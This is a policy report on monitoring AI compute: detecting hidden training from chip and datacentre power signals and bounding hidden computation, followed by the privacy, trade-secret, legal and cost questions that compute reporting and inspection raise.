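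The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowed training by 28% to 69%, so the same run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours. A government racing to build a model might accept that, but a commercial developer renting chips probably would not. Training also seems harder to disguise when it runs on several chips. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of such training, on machines with up to eight chips, because traffic between the chips gave the classifier more information.

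### Comparing a chip's work with the declaration

A classifier may make many more errors on work that doesn't resemble the examples it was fitted to. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to new recordings from an H200. One labelled all the prefill as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden training run entirely. An inspector could not have predicted either failure from how the classifiers were fitted.

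Kimpson therefore tested an approach that Scher and Thiergart had described, which needs no examples of training. The operator declares what its chips will do, the inspector records the current while they do it, and a statistical model later flags anything that looks different. The monitor checks overlapping five-second windows and raises an alarm only if at least three out of five in a row differ from the recordings.

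The experiment used 23.4 hours of current readings from one H200. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. On the day of the main test, Kimpson hid episodes of training, lasting between five seconds and four minutes, in the declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted in the test, typically three seconds after they began, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

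The false-alarm figure is less informative than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarms during the declared inference, but that lasted less than half an hour, so the true rate could be as high as six an hour. The test day also included no prefill, the kind of inference that other classifiers had confused with training.

An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, but that work may not be training. When Kimpson ran ordinary non-AI programs that were missing from the declaration, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Declaring all work would be manageable at a site that serves a few models all day. A general cloud provider would struggle, since it would have to declare every type of work its customers might run and let an inspector record each one.

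The monitor's reliability depends on those recordings. If they leave out a declared activity, the monitor usually fails in an obvious way. Without recordings of idle chips, for example, it raised an alarm during 99.97% of declared idle time. It is more dangerous if the operator has contaminated the recordings with training, because the monitor can then miss hidden training while raising no false alarms, and so appear to work perfectly. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must supervise the recordings and should sometimes run known training to see whether the alarm goes off. They should also record on several days, because a monitor that used a few minutes of one session as its reference flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

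### False alarms among 100,000 chips

Most of the chips an inspector checks will probably be doing what their operator says, so even a 3% false-positive rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips that are supposed to do only inference, and 1% of them are secretly training. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag 989 of the 1,000 training chips. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 99,000, or about 3,029, so only about one alarm in four would be real.

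Those rates apply to a single half-minute of readings, and a day has 2,880 half-minutes. An inspector who followed up every alarm would face more than eight million false ones a day. Kimpson's monitor raises one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, which would still come to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips.

Requiring several alarms from the same chip can greatly reduce this number, but only if the errors are random. If each reading has an independent 3.06% chance of being wrong, the chance of three wrong readings in a row is about one in 35,000. But if the errors come from chips running an unusual kind of inference that always resembles training, the classifier will flag the same chips every time, and repeated readings won't help.

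| Rule for raising an alarm | Training chips flagged, random errors | Other chips flagged, random errors | Other chips flagged, if the same ones are always misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half-minute reading | 989 | 3,029 | 3,029 |
| Three readings in a row | 967 | 3 | 3,029 |
| At least half of the 120 readings in an hour | 1,000 | 0 | 3,029 |

The truth is probably somewhere between the last two columns. Some errors come from momentary fluctuations, but the difficulty with prefill shows that others are systematic. An inspector could correct the systematic errors by investigating each kind of unusual work once and then adding it to the classifier's examples. The first weeks of monitoring would therefore take the most work.

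Repeated readings also help detect disguised training. At a detection rate of 43%, a training chip would set off about 51 alarms an hour, while a chip doing inference would set off fewer than four. These figures again assume that errors are random, but a disguise that works on one reading may well work on the next.

The inspector can also compare chips. A thousand chips training one model would normally be in the same part of a data centre, and almost all of them would be flagged together. Random false alarms would be scattered across the building at a rate of about three in a hundred. A block of 1,000 chips all running the same unusual inference job could still look suspicious, but the inspector would have one case to investigate instead of a thousand.

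### From single chips to data centres

These experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Kimpson also used one. The model in Kimpson's experiment had 168 million parameters, compared with 405 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model. All three studies used Nvidia hardware, so they give little direct evidence about Google's or Huawei's chips.

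Placing a sensor on every chip in a large data centre would also be a huge job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined whether one meter on the supply to the whole building could detect training instead. In some ways a building should be easier to monitor than a chip. When the power draw of 10,000 chips rises and falls together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out and grow only about 100-fold. The pauses for communication also make the swings much larger. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, each training step changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, whereas published measurements suggest a drop of around 30% when a large cluster stops to exchange results.

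The rhythm varies because each step lasts until the slowest chip finishes, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. Their software divides the power record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame, even if it drifts slowly. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of training runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

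In simulations, the new method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. That is much more detail than a utility needs for billing, but it isn't demanding for a purpose-built meter.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate per period would mean about three false alarms a day at a data centre without hidden training. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by adding up the evidence over the day and raising an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for such a site. Of 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, three produced a false alarm.

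They also tried eight families of disguise, most of which had little effect. The best one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the daily test still caught 44% of such runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer observation would not have exposed most of the remaining 13%, because a run that was hard to detect in the morning usually had the same rhythm in the afternoon, so the evidence did not build up over time. In a small experiment, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93%. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

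The main weakness of these results is that the data centre was simulated. The simulated training load is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference load themselves and have not checked it against real power data. They searched for rhythms with periods between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Dominion's 2.5-second cycle is within that range, but the slowest cycles measured on H100 clusters last tens of seconds. The software could search for slower rhythms, but it would need longer frames of data.

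Other sources can also produce a training-like rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention a chip's own power-management system, groups of servers that handle only prefill, and large synchronized batches of inference. An inspector could keep a list of known sources for each site, as physicists do for their instruments. A rhythm from permitted training would be harder to deal with. If the rules allow a site to fine-tune models or train small ones, detecting a rhythm doesn't establish a violation.

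Efforts to protect the grid may also weaken the signal. Utilities dislike sudden swings in demand, and *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* reports that Southern Company, another American utility, limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts at the frequencies typical of training. A cluster drawing 133 megawatts, enough for a run the size of Grok 4's, would swing by about 40 megawatts if its power dropped 30% at each pause. Its owner would probably have to install batteries or other equipment to smooth the load, even with no intention of hiding the training. A swing of several megawatts might remain, but if the smoothing were complete, a meter at the edge of the site would detect no swings. The inspector would then need to put the meter between the batteries and the chips, or measure the batteries.

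Grid measurements could help detect training spread across several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) explains that when one training job runs across several campuses, the power use of each follows the same rhythm. An inspector with readings from all the campuses could look for this shared rhythm. The match would be much weaker for training methods that let each site work alone for many batches.

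### Why the amount of computation is harder to measure

A compute threshold depends on how many operations a training run took, which is much harder to establish from power measurements than whether the chips were training. The rhythm of training in power use comes from the order in which chips do their work, and an operator can't change that order freely without making training slower or less effective. But to convert energy into a number of operations, an inspector has to know how much energy each operation took, and this varies a great deal.

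In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy different operations use on A100 chips. The energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold difference. Most of the difference came from the number format, since calculations with shorter numbers need less energy. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a further factor of almost two. A power meter can't register any of these details, so the same reading could come from very different numbers of operations.

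They then calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power record could fail to rule out:

β = the smaller of [h × (r₁ − r₀) + g] ÷ r_c and (1 − h) × k

The symbols mean:

- β, the hidden computation as a share of the chip's capacity, which is the number of operations it could perform at peak speed in the declared number format
- h, the share of that capacity that the declared work uses
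- r₁ and r₀, the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation
- g, the uncertainty about idle power and other overheads, spread over the chip's full capacity
- r_c, the lowest plausible energy per hidden operation
- k, how many times faster the chip works in the hidden work's number format than in the declared one

The first expression is the energy that the inspector can't account for, converted into operations. The second is the time the chip has left after finishing its declared work. For declared work in 16-bit numbers, the A100 measurements give r₁ = 2.19, r₀ = 1.10, g = 0.13 and r_c = 0.51, all in picojoules. Hidden work in 8-bit numbers could run twice as fast, so k is 2. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42% of the chip's capacity and both expressions come to about 1.16, so the power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity.

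The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit, which assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one honest and one with hidden work. The most they hid was 0.41 of capacity, so the real limit lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure would be far too much for a treaty to allow.

The ceiling is lower when more information is available. The last column of the table applies the shares to 100,000 H100s running for six months, which could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP at peak speed. This is only a rough illustration, because the measurements come from a different chip.

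| What the inspector knows or can assume (each row adds to the one above) | Hidden computation not ruled out, as a share of capacity | For 100,000 H100s over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Energy used by the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two realistic language-model tests | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
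| The chip is never cold and unused, so its overhead varies less | 0.059 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Re-running the declared work makes the largest single difference in absolute terms, but it helps only if the inspector also knows the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, because energy per operation changes with clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of establishing the clock speed can currently be deployed, and that without one the ceiling stays at about 1. Everything below the first row of the table is therefore unachievable for now.

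Even the strictest row would allow a training run nine times the size of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A power meter is therefore much better suited to a site whose operator has promised not to train at all than to one where training is allowed up to a limit. At the second kind of site, the rhythm of power use could help show when training took place, but the inspector would need other evidence of its size.

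## Privacy, trade secrets and civil liberties

Power meter readings would not give inspectors enough information to check compliance with a treaty on computation, but they may still reveal more to rivals than the operator would like. Other monitoring methods could likewise expose developers' trade secrets and cause cloud customers to lose control of personal and business data. American and European law limits what governments can demand, and some critics expect any monitoring system to expand beyond its original purpose.

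### Developers' trade secrets

A frontier developer's most valuable secrets are its weights, its training data, and the architecture and settings it chose after many failed experiments. The developer needs evidence from all three to prove how it trained a model. A competitor that obtained this evidence could save years of work, and the developer could not undo the leak. Even a company that follows every rule therefore has a reason to refuse inspection.

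Designers of verification schemes reply that hashes, a neutral cluster and telemetry would let an inspector check the evidence without seeing it.

Hashes protect weights well because nobody can guess billions of numbers, but they protect training data less well. An inspector who received a separate hash for every document could hash a pirated book and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it.

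A neutral cluster that outputs only "pass" or "fail" releases very little information. Shavit's worldwide scheme would test about 700,000 snapshots a year, and the results would total less than 90 kilobytes, compared with 810 gigabytes for the weights of Llama 3.1 405B. But a single result can be valuable if the inspector chooses the test. Testing whether a model was trained with a particular method could confirm a rival's best guess, so the two sides would have to agree beforehand on which kinds of test to permit.

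Telemetry is harder to assess because physical signals can reveal part of a model's design. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine chip readings "content-agnostic" because collecting them requires no access to weights, training data or settings. But their paper and one by Kimpson and colleagues both cite a 2022 experiment by Maia and colleagues, who used the magnetic field around a graphics chip's power cable to work out the structure of the neural network the chip was running.

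The risk depends largely on how often the sensor takes a reading. Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that takes ten million readings a second. If one layer of a network takes a millisecond to run, that probe would take 10,000 readings of it. Their classifier still worked well with one reading in 256, which would be about 39 for that layer. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry takes one reading a second, which is too few to separate the layers.

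Slow readings can still reveal a model's approximate size. If a cluster of 107,000 H100s at 30% utilisation completes a training step every 2.5 seconds, each step takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. A rival who guessed that each batch contained 16 million tokens could use the standard formula to estimate that the model had about 830 billion active parameters. A guess of eight million tokens would double the estimate. Developers might reasonably want to keep even a rough estimate like this private.

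A domestic regulator receives facts instead of hashes, so developers also have to trust its security. Two trade associations raised this about the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (CCIA, 2024) accepted that the Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of the reports, but asked for an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) objected to filing by email because someone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and the message containing its password. SIIA wanted the department to keep the reports on an isolated system.

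Neither association opposed the reporting duty itself, and secure filing would address much of their concern, so the trade-secrets objection is manageable for domestic reports. It is much stronger against inspection by a rival state, where answering it depends on a trusted cluster that doesn't exist.

### Cloud customers' confidentiality

Even a bill can reveal a cloud customer's plans. If a start-up rents 20,000 chips for three months, anyone who sees the bill can guess that the company is preparing a new model. Identity records can also expose individuals, including people with good reasons to keep their work private.

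The US Commerce Department's January 2024 cloud proposal drew many objections of this kind. Its identity checks were meant for foreign customers, but providers would have had to check every customer to find out who was foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, warned that people would in effect need a licence to use the internet.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, noted that a driving licence doesn't prove that someone is an American citizen or permanent resident, so providers carrying out the checks might ask for a passport or green card (CDT, 2024). Many would then keep copies to show auditors. The group was particularly concerned about journalists, dissidents and business people who travel abroad, and wanted providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them.

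Foreign customers would have had even less privacy. For two years after an account closed or was last used, providers would have kept the customer's name, address, payment details, and the time and IP address of every login. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that such collections would attract hackers and government demands for the data. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, made a similar point about scanned identity papers.

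Several critics also doubted that the checks would work. CCIA and ten other associations (2024) argued in a joint letter that criminals would give false details, and cited a presidential advisory committee that had found identity checks unlikely to reduce abuse. Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

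Cloud companies have a commercial reason to resist such rules, but the digital-rights groups made similar privacy arguments. Most of the objections, however, concern the half of the proposal aimed at cybercrime, which could have covered anyone renting a small server. The software association BSA (2024), whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, thought customer identification could play an important role in AI policy if it focused on the most capable models.

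Heim and colleagues propose that narrower focus, which is the best reply to the privacy objection. A customer would need about 10,700 H100s running for a year at 30% utilisation to perform 10²⁶ operations. A provider would already know any customer signing a contract of that size, so an identity check would add little.

Detecting split runs makes the focus harder to maintain. Seferis and Fist would start looking at workloads of 10²⁴ operations, which 107 H100s could complete in a year. That would bring in universities and small companies, though very few private individuals. They suggest using code numbers instead of names, but this would give the largest customers little protection. Only a handful of companies could be responsible for a workload of 10²⁶ operations, and a rival could probably guess which one. The big cloud companies are rivals of some of their customers, so a central body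 should hold the combined records.

BSA proposed keeping records for 90 days instead of two years. Ninety days is sensible for login addresses but too short for computing totals. If a developer trained for four months at one provider and then four at another, the first provider could delete its record before the run ended. The law could require providers to keep usage totals for two years and delete identity documents as soon as they have checked them. With these limits, the confidentiality objection is much weaker, although it was a good reason to reject the January proposal as written.

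### American law

The most immediate legal problem with the January proposal was the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. There are exceptions, such as the customer's consent or a danger to life. Under the proposal, providers' reports on foreign customers' training runs would have included names, addresses and means of payment, without any legal process.

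Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, pointed out that the proposal's definition of a cloud provider closely matched one in the Stored Communications Act. Salgado was formerly Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt had been the top lawyer for US intelligence. They argued that the emergency-powers law behind the proposal could not override the Act, which was later and more specific. BSA added that details of a training run might count as the content of communications, for which the government would need a warrant.

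Congress could solve the problem by writing an exception into the Act. BSA suggested instead that the customer report its own large training run and the provider check only that it has done so. This would avoid the conflict, but the government would need a subpoena to check the customer's report against the provider's own figures.

The Stored Communications Act offers limited protection. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) says the Act still lets the government compel providers to disclose some user content without a warrant. The Act also covers only services offered to the public, so it would not shield a developer that uses its own data centre.

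#### Keeping records and inspecting them

The Constitution gives the government fairly broad power to require record keeping. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring banks to keep records of customers' transactions and report large cash ones. The Court did not regard record keeping as a search, because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Heim and colleagues' main proposal follows the same pattern.

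Routine reporting goes further, but the Court upheld the banks' reporting duties too. Justice Powell warned in a separate opinion that extending them significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities and beliefs. A company's chip-hours reveal much less, so a report limited to computing totals would probably be easier to defend.

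Inspection on demand is more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. A law like California's vetoed SB 1047, which would have opened customer records to the Attorney General on request, would be safer if officials had to use a subpoena that the operator could challenge.

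In *Patel*, the Court also described an exception for closely regulated industries as narrow. It had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. Inspectors would therefore probably need a warrant to enter an American data centre without its owner's consent, but they might not need to suspect a violation. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Court accepted warrants based on a neutral plan for choosing sites, and Shavit's random sampling of chips would fit that requirement well.

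#### Data held by another company

People used to have almost no constitutional privacy in records they had given to a company. The Supreme Court limited that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case in which investigators had obtained 127 days of a man's location data from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that he kept a privacy interest in the data, but it called its decision narrow and did not question the use of ordinary business records.

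A corporate customer's bill looks like an ordinary business record, but a two-year log of the time and IP address of every login is closer to tracking a person's movements. The January proposal required such logs only for foreign customers, and foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. If the proposal is extended to domestic customers, it should leave out the login data.

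#### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, but courts are usually more lenient toward rules that require them to disclose plain commercial facts, such as a FLOP count. A law that requires companies to publish opinions is more likely to be blocked. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer might raise the same objection to publishing its views on catastrophic risk, but it would have a weaker case against confidentially reporting the size of a training run.

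Trade secrets can also count as property. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's data confidential and then discloses it. The ruling gives regulators a financial reason to guard the data but doesn't stop them from collecting it.

American law therefore restricts how the government can monitor computing more than whether it can. A monitoring program has a good chance of surviving a court challenge if it relies on confidential records, narrow reports and subpoenas that recipients can contest, but not if it gives the government open-ended access on demand.

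### European law

EU law is stricter about personal data and gives companies less room to withhold business secrets from regulators. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about people, so it applies to the name of the employee who opened the account but mostly not to a company's chip-hours. Anyone who collects personal data must limit it to what the purpose requires and delete it when that purpose ends.

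An EU law could require customer identification, but the duty would have to be proportionate. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about practically all users' communications. In 2022 it struck down a rule giving the general public access to registers of companies' beneficial owners, but left the authorities' access in place. A confidential register of very large compute customers would have a better chance of surviving a court challenge than a public register or a record of everyone who rents a server.

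American requirements are harder to reconcile with the GDPR, because a foreign law doesn't by itself give a company a legal basis for collecting Europeans' data. CDT considered the proposed two-year retention period inconsistent with the GDPR. The CCIA joint letter warned that the proposal could increase tension over the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies transfer personal data from the EU to the US.

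The EU AI Act makes regulators mainly responsible for protecting business secrets. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. A developer can dispute the scope of a request but can't refuse a lawful one merely because the information is secret.

### Expansion and abuse

A monitoring system is hard to build but easy to extend. Once providers have identified their largest customers, a government can lower the threshold or use the same records for another purpose. Whoever controls the rules may also use them against political opponents or foreign competitors.

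Reporting rules can come to cover more activity without anyone voting to expand them. American banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Inflation has made that sum worth far less, and banks now file about 20 million such reports a year. A fixed compute threshold also tends to cover more training runs over time, because ordinary runs keep getting larger.

Better algorithms add pressure to lower the threshold. If a regulator kept pace by halving it every nine months, starting from 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would fall in about ten years to the number of operations a single H100 can perform in one year.

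Some supporters want monitoring to become more intrusive. Commenting on the September 2024 reporting rule, the Future of Life Institute recommended a chip registry and then "progressively more direct verification", including mechanisms on the chips to check their location and use. There are good reasons to want better evidence than self-reporting, but critics are right that more intrusive rules might follow the first one.

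A monitoring rule can have a broad purpose from the start. The January 2024 proposal covered models that could help with "malicious cyber-enabled activity", which it defined to include spreading misinformation. CDT argued that almost any large model would qualify. The proposal would have let Commerce set the technical conditions later, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that Commerce planned to do so without public consultation.

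Shavit replies that his scheme can't prevent small-scale training, which he thinks reduces the risk of overreach by authoritarian governments. His ethical objection to policing personal computers implies that once a dangerous ability needs only a few chips, a regulator should give up on compute monitoring and rely on other measures.

Shavit's limit helps keep weight snapshots from spreading to gaming cards, which lack the necessary firmware. It does not limit identity checks at cloud providers. A government could extend those checks to every customer by changing the threshold.

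#### Back doors

Foreign governments also worry that the US government could control American chips with monitoring features. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator mentioned calls by American legislators for location tracking in exported chips.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company post that hackers could find and use a built-in kill switch. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages and turned out to have security flaws. Reber distinguished such hardware from optional software that the owner controls, like a tool for finding a lost phone.

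Nvidia partly blurred that distinction when it made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. The software reports on a chip without disabling it, so it is not a kill switch. A government that already suspects American suppliers may still not be reassured.

Petrie and colleagues try to address the problem through the design of their guarantee processor. Besides opening the plans to every government, they would keep the circuits that respond to tampering separate from the processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Their list of possible baseline rules includes "irrevocably allowed workloads", which would protect some uses from later restrictions.

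If a chip needs regular updates to keep working, as has been suggested, whoever signs the updates could disable it by withholding one. Requiring a quorum of states to agree would make this harder for a single government, but a coalition could still outvote the country that owns the chips. Open designs therefore address the fear of back doors fairly well for chips that only report, but poorly for chips that outsiders can switch off.

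#### The right to compute

Montana responded to fears of government control with the Right to Compute Act, which its governor signed in April 2025. Under the act, the state may restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This standard resembles the strictest test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. New Hampshire legislators also proposed adding a right to compute to their state constitution.

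Such laws would make it hard for a state to require permits for training. They are less of an obstacle to reporting requirements, because a company that files a report can still use its chips, though it might argue that a heavy reporting burden is itself a restriction. They also can't block a valid federal law. They are mainly useful for limiting the expansion of monitoring, since a state that wanted to monitor small users would have to justify the need in court.

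Legal limits like these can reduce the danger of abuse, but a later legislature can repeal them, so the expansion objection is the hardest of the four to answer. It is a strong reason not to build remote switches into chips, but a weaker reason to oppose confidential records about a few very large companies.

### Three test cases

The table applies the main thresholds to a university that owns 500 H100s, a hospital that rents 64 for a month to train a model on patient records, and a person who rents one for a weekend. It assumes all three are American and achieve 30% utilisation.

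| | University, 500 chips for a year | Hospital, 64 chips for a month | Individual, one chip for a weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computation | 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Above the EU's 10²⁵ or California's 10²⁶ threshold? | No | No | No |
| Above Seferis and Fist's 10²⁴ level for suspicious workloads? | Yes | No | No |
| Nationality check under the January 2024 proposal? | No, because it owns its chips | Yes | Yes |

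The university would need more than two years to reach 10²⁵ operations, even if it used all 500 of its chips for a single model. A registry entry for the chips would reveal little. Weight snapshots would be more intrusive. At the inspection rate Shavit calculated for detecting runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would examine about 12 of the chips a year and ask for some 35 training transcripts. Researchers and students would have to keep a transcript of every experiment in case an inspector chose it. If the rule covered only runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would examine about one chip a year. Exempting sites this small would be simpler, though the exemption should end if several of them trained a model together.

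The hospital could comply with requirements for billing data and telemetry without exposing patients, because neither contains their records. But a training transcript includes the training data, and the weights may also be sensitive, since models can memorise parts of what they were trained on. Sending either to an outside inspector would put medical confidentiality at risk to check a run 2,000 times smaller than California's threshold. The provider's chip count can already rule out a frontier run, so there is no reason to ask for more.

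An individual renting one H100 would have to run it for more than 10,000 years to reach California's threshold. The chip also has only about 0.13% of the processing power at which the November 2026 remote-access rule applies. Yet under the January 2024 proposal, this person might have had to show a passport, and the cloud provider would have kept a foreign customer's login history for two years. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) called such checks a threat to online free speech. Checking someone who rents a single chip would not help monitor AI training.

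### Safeguards

The following rules would meet most of these objections without giving up the ability to find very large training runs:

- The law should set a minimum size for identity checks, for example 10²⁴ operations a year, and exclude personal computers altogether.
- Providers should record chip numbers, dates and computing totals, but not customers' code, data or login histories.
- Officials should need a subpoena to see a provider's records, and the provider should be able to challenge it before facing a penalty. Developers would report the largest runs themselves.
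- Providers should delete identity documents after checking them and usage totals after two years.
- Power sensors should take readings no more often than the test requires. Raw readings should stay at the site, with only the result going to the inspector.
- Regulators should receive reports through a secure system, exempt them from public-records requests and punish officials who leak them.
- The law should ban unrelated uses of the data, such as tax or immigration enforcement, and an independent auditor should review who has looked at it.
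- Any lower threshold should require public consultation and a new vote by the legislature. The whole scheme should expire after a few years unless legislators renew it.
- Chips with monitoring features should have designs that buyers can examine. No single company or government should be able to disable them remotely, whether by sending a command or by withholding an update.

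## What monitoring costs and who pays

The cost of monitoring depends mainly on how much a government is willing to accept without checking. Reading a developer's report costs very little. Checking the report against a cloud provider's records costs more, and checking it against what the chips did can take a noticeable share of a training budget. Companies bear most of these costs at first, although cloud providers can pass theirs on to customers.

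### Developers' paperwork

Commerce estimated in the Federal Register that its September 2024 reporting rule would take the companies it covered a total of 5,000 hours a year. If lawyers did all the work at $157 an hour, the rate Commerce used in another notice that year, the total cost would be $785,000 a year. With 15 companies, the top of the department's range, the average would be about 333 hours, or $52,000, per company each year.

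A training run above the threshold costs far more. The price of 10²⁶ operations on H100s at 30% utilisation, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour, is:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $187 million

The figures in brackets are the chip's peak speed, its utilisation and the seconds in an hour. One company's share of the paperwork would cost about 0.03% of the price of a single run, or 0.4% if that company had to do all 5,000 hours. The estimate excludes the safety tests and security measures that Commerce would have asked about, but most frontier developers already pay for those.

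### Customer checks at cloud providers

The January 2024 cloud rule would have reached many more companies. Commerce estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that it would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was so wide largely because the department didn't know how many firms the rule would affect. Commerce assumed 25 firms for the low figure, some of which already had suitable procedures, and 1,837 for the high figure, based on a count of industries that resell cloud services.

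Assuming a mid-range number of firms, the Commerce Department expected that learning the rule and setting up customer checks would take 245,229 hours of work. Updates and annual certificates would take another 84,494 hours, and dealing with foreign resellers and reporting on foreign customers would take 127,328 hours.

Each identity check takes 20 minutes of a manager's time, which costs only about $39. The high estimate reaches $171.7 million mainly because it assumes that every firm opens 1,000 relevant accounts a year and revises its procedures three times. Those two items make up 84% of the total.

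A rule aimed only at AI training would avoid most of the account checks. A customer that rents 107 H100s for a year, enough for 10²⁴ operations, would pay about $1.9 million at $2 an hour per chip. If tracing the customer's owners took a lawyer a full week, that would add $6,280, or 0.3%, to the bill.

Commerce's figures support the complaint that such rules burden small cloud companies most. Each firm would spend between $8,100 and $44,700 a year to learn the rule and to write, update and certify its procedures, not counting the cost of checking customers. The higher figure is 4.5% of revenue for a provider that takes in $1 million a year, but negligible for the four large providers that Commerce said dominate the market.

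The department considered exempting small firms but decided against it, arguing that attackers could exploit any unregulated provider. That argument makes sense for cyberattacks, which may need only one server, but much less sense for training. A provider with 107 H100s could host at most 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year, so a developer would need a hundred such providers to avoid the checks. A monitoring law could exempt providers that small at little risk.

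The November 2026 remote-access rule adds to existing export paperwork. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Annoying Licensing Forms* reports the official estimate that providing licensing, shipping and enforcement information takes 97,456 hours a year across 2.2 million respondents, with no response taking more than two hours. The new ownership checks, which the Bureau of Industry and Security also requires of foreign chip factories, will take longer than a form. Still, renting out 760 H100s, roughly the rule's limit, would bring in about $13 million a year at $2 an hour each. An operator could afford weeks of legal work on such a contract, and would lose far more if it had to turn the customer away.

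### Chips, data centres and slower computation

Methods that test what the chips did are more expensive because they use computing time. The table lists their costs for a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would itself cost about $935 million at the same rental price.

| Measure | Share of the run's computation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry once a second | Close to none | Close to none |
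| Choi and colleagues' tests of a training transcript | 1.3% | $12 million |
| Re-running 22 segments out of 1,000 | 2.2% | $21 million |
| Weight snapshots that each stop a 100,000-chip cluster for a second | More than 10% | More than $94 million |

The snapshot figure assumes that training pauses for each snapshot, which the method doesn't require. This is a reason to design snapshots that don't interrupt training. The re-running figure leaves out the cost of building a cluster that both sides trust, which could be much larger than the cost of using it.

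Adding monitoring circuits to a chip might take up little space. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would need fewer than 400 million transistors, which is under 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Most of the cost would be in design and testing.

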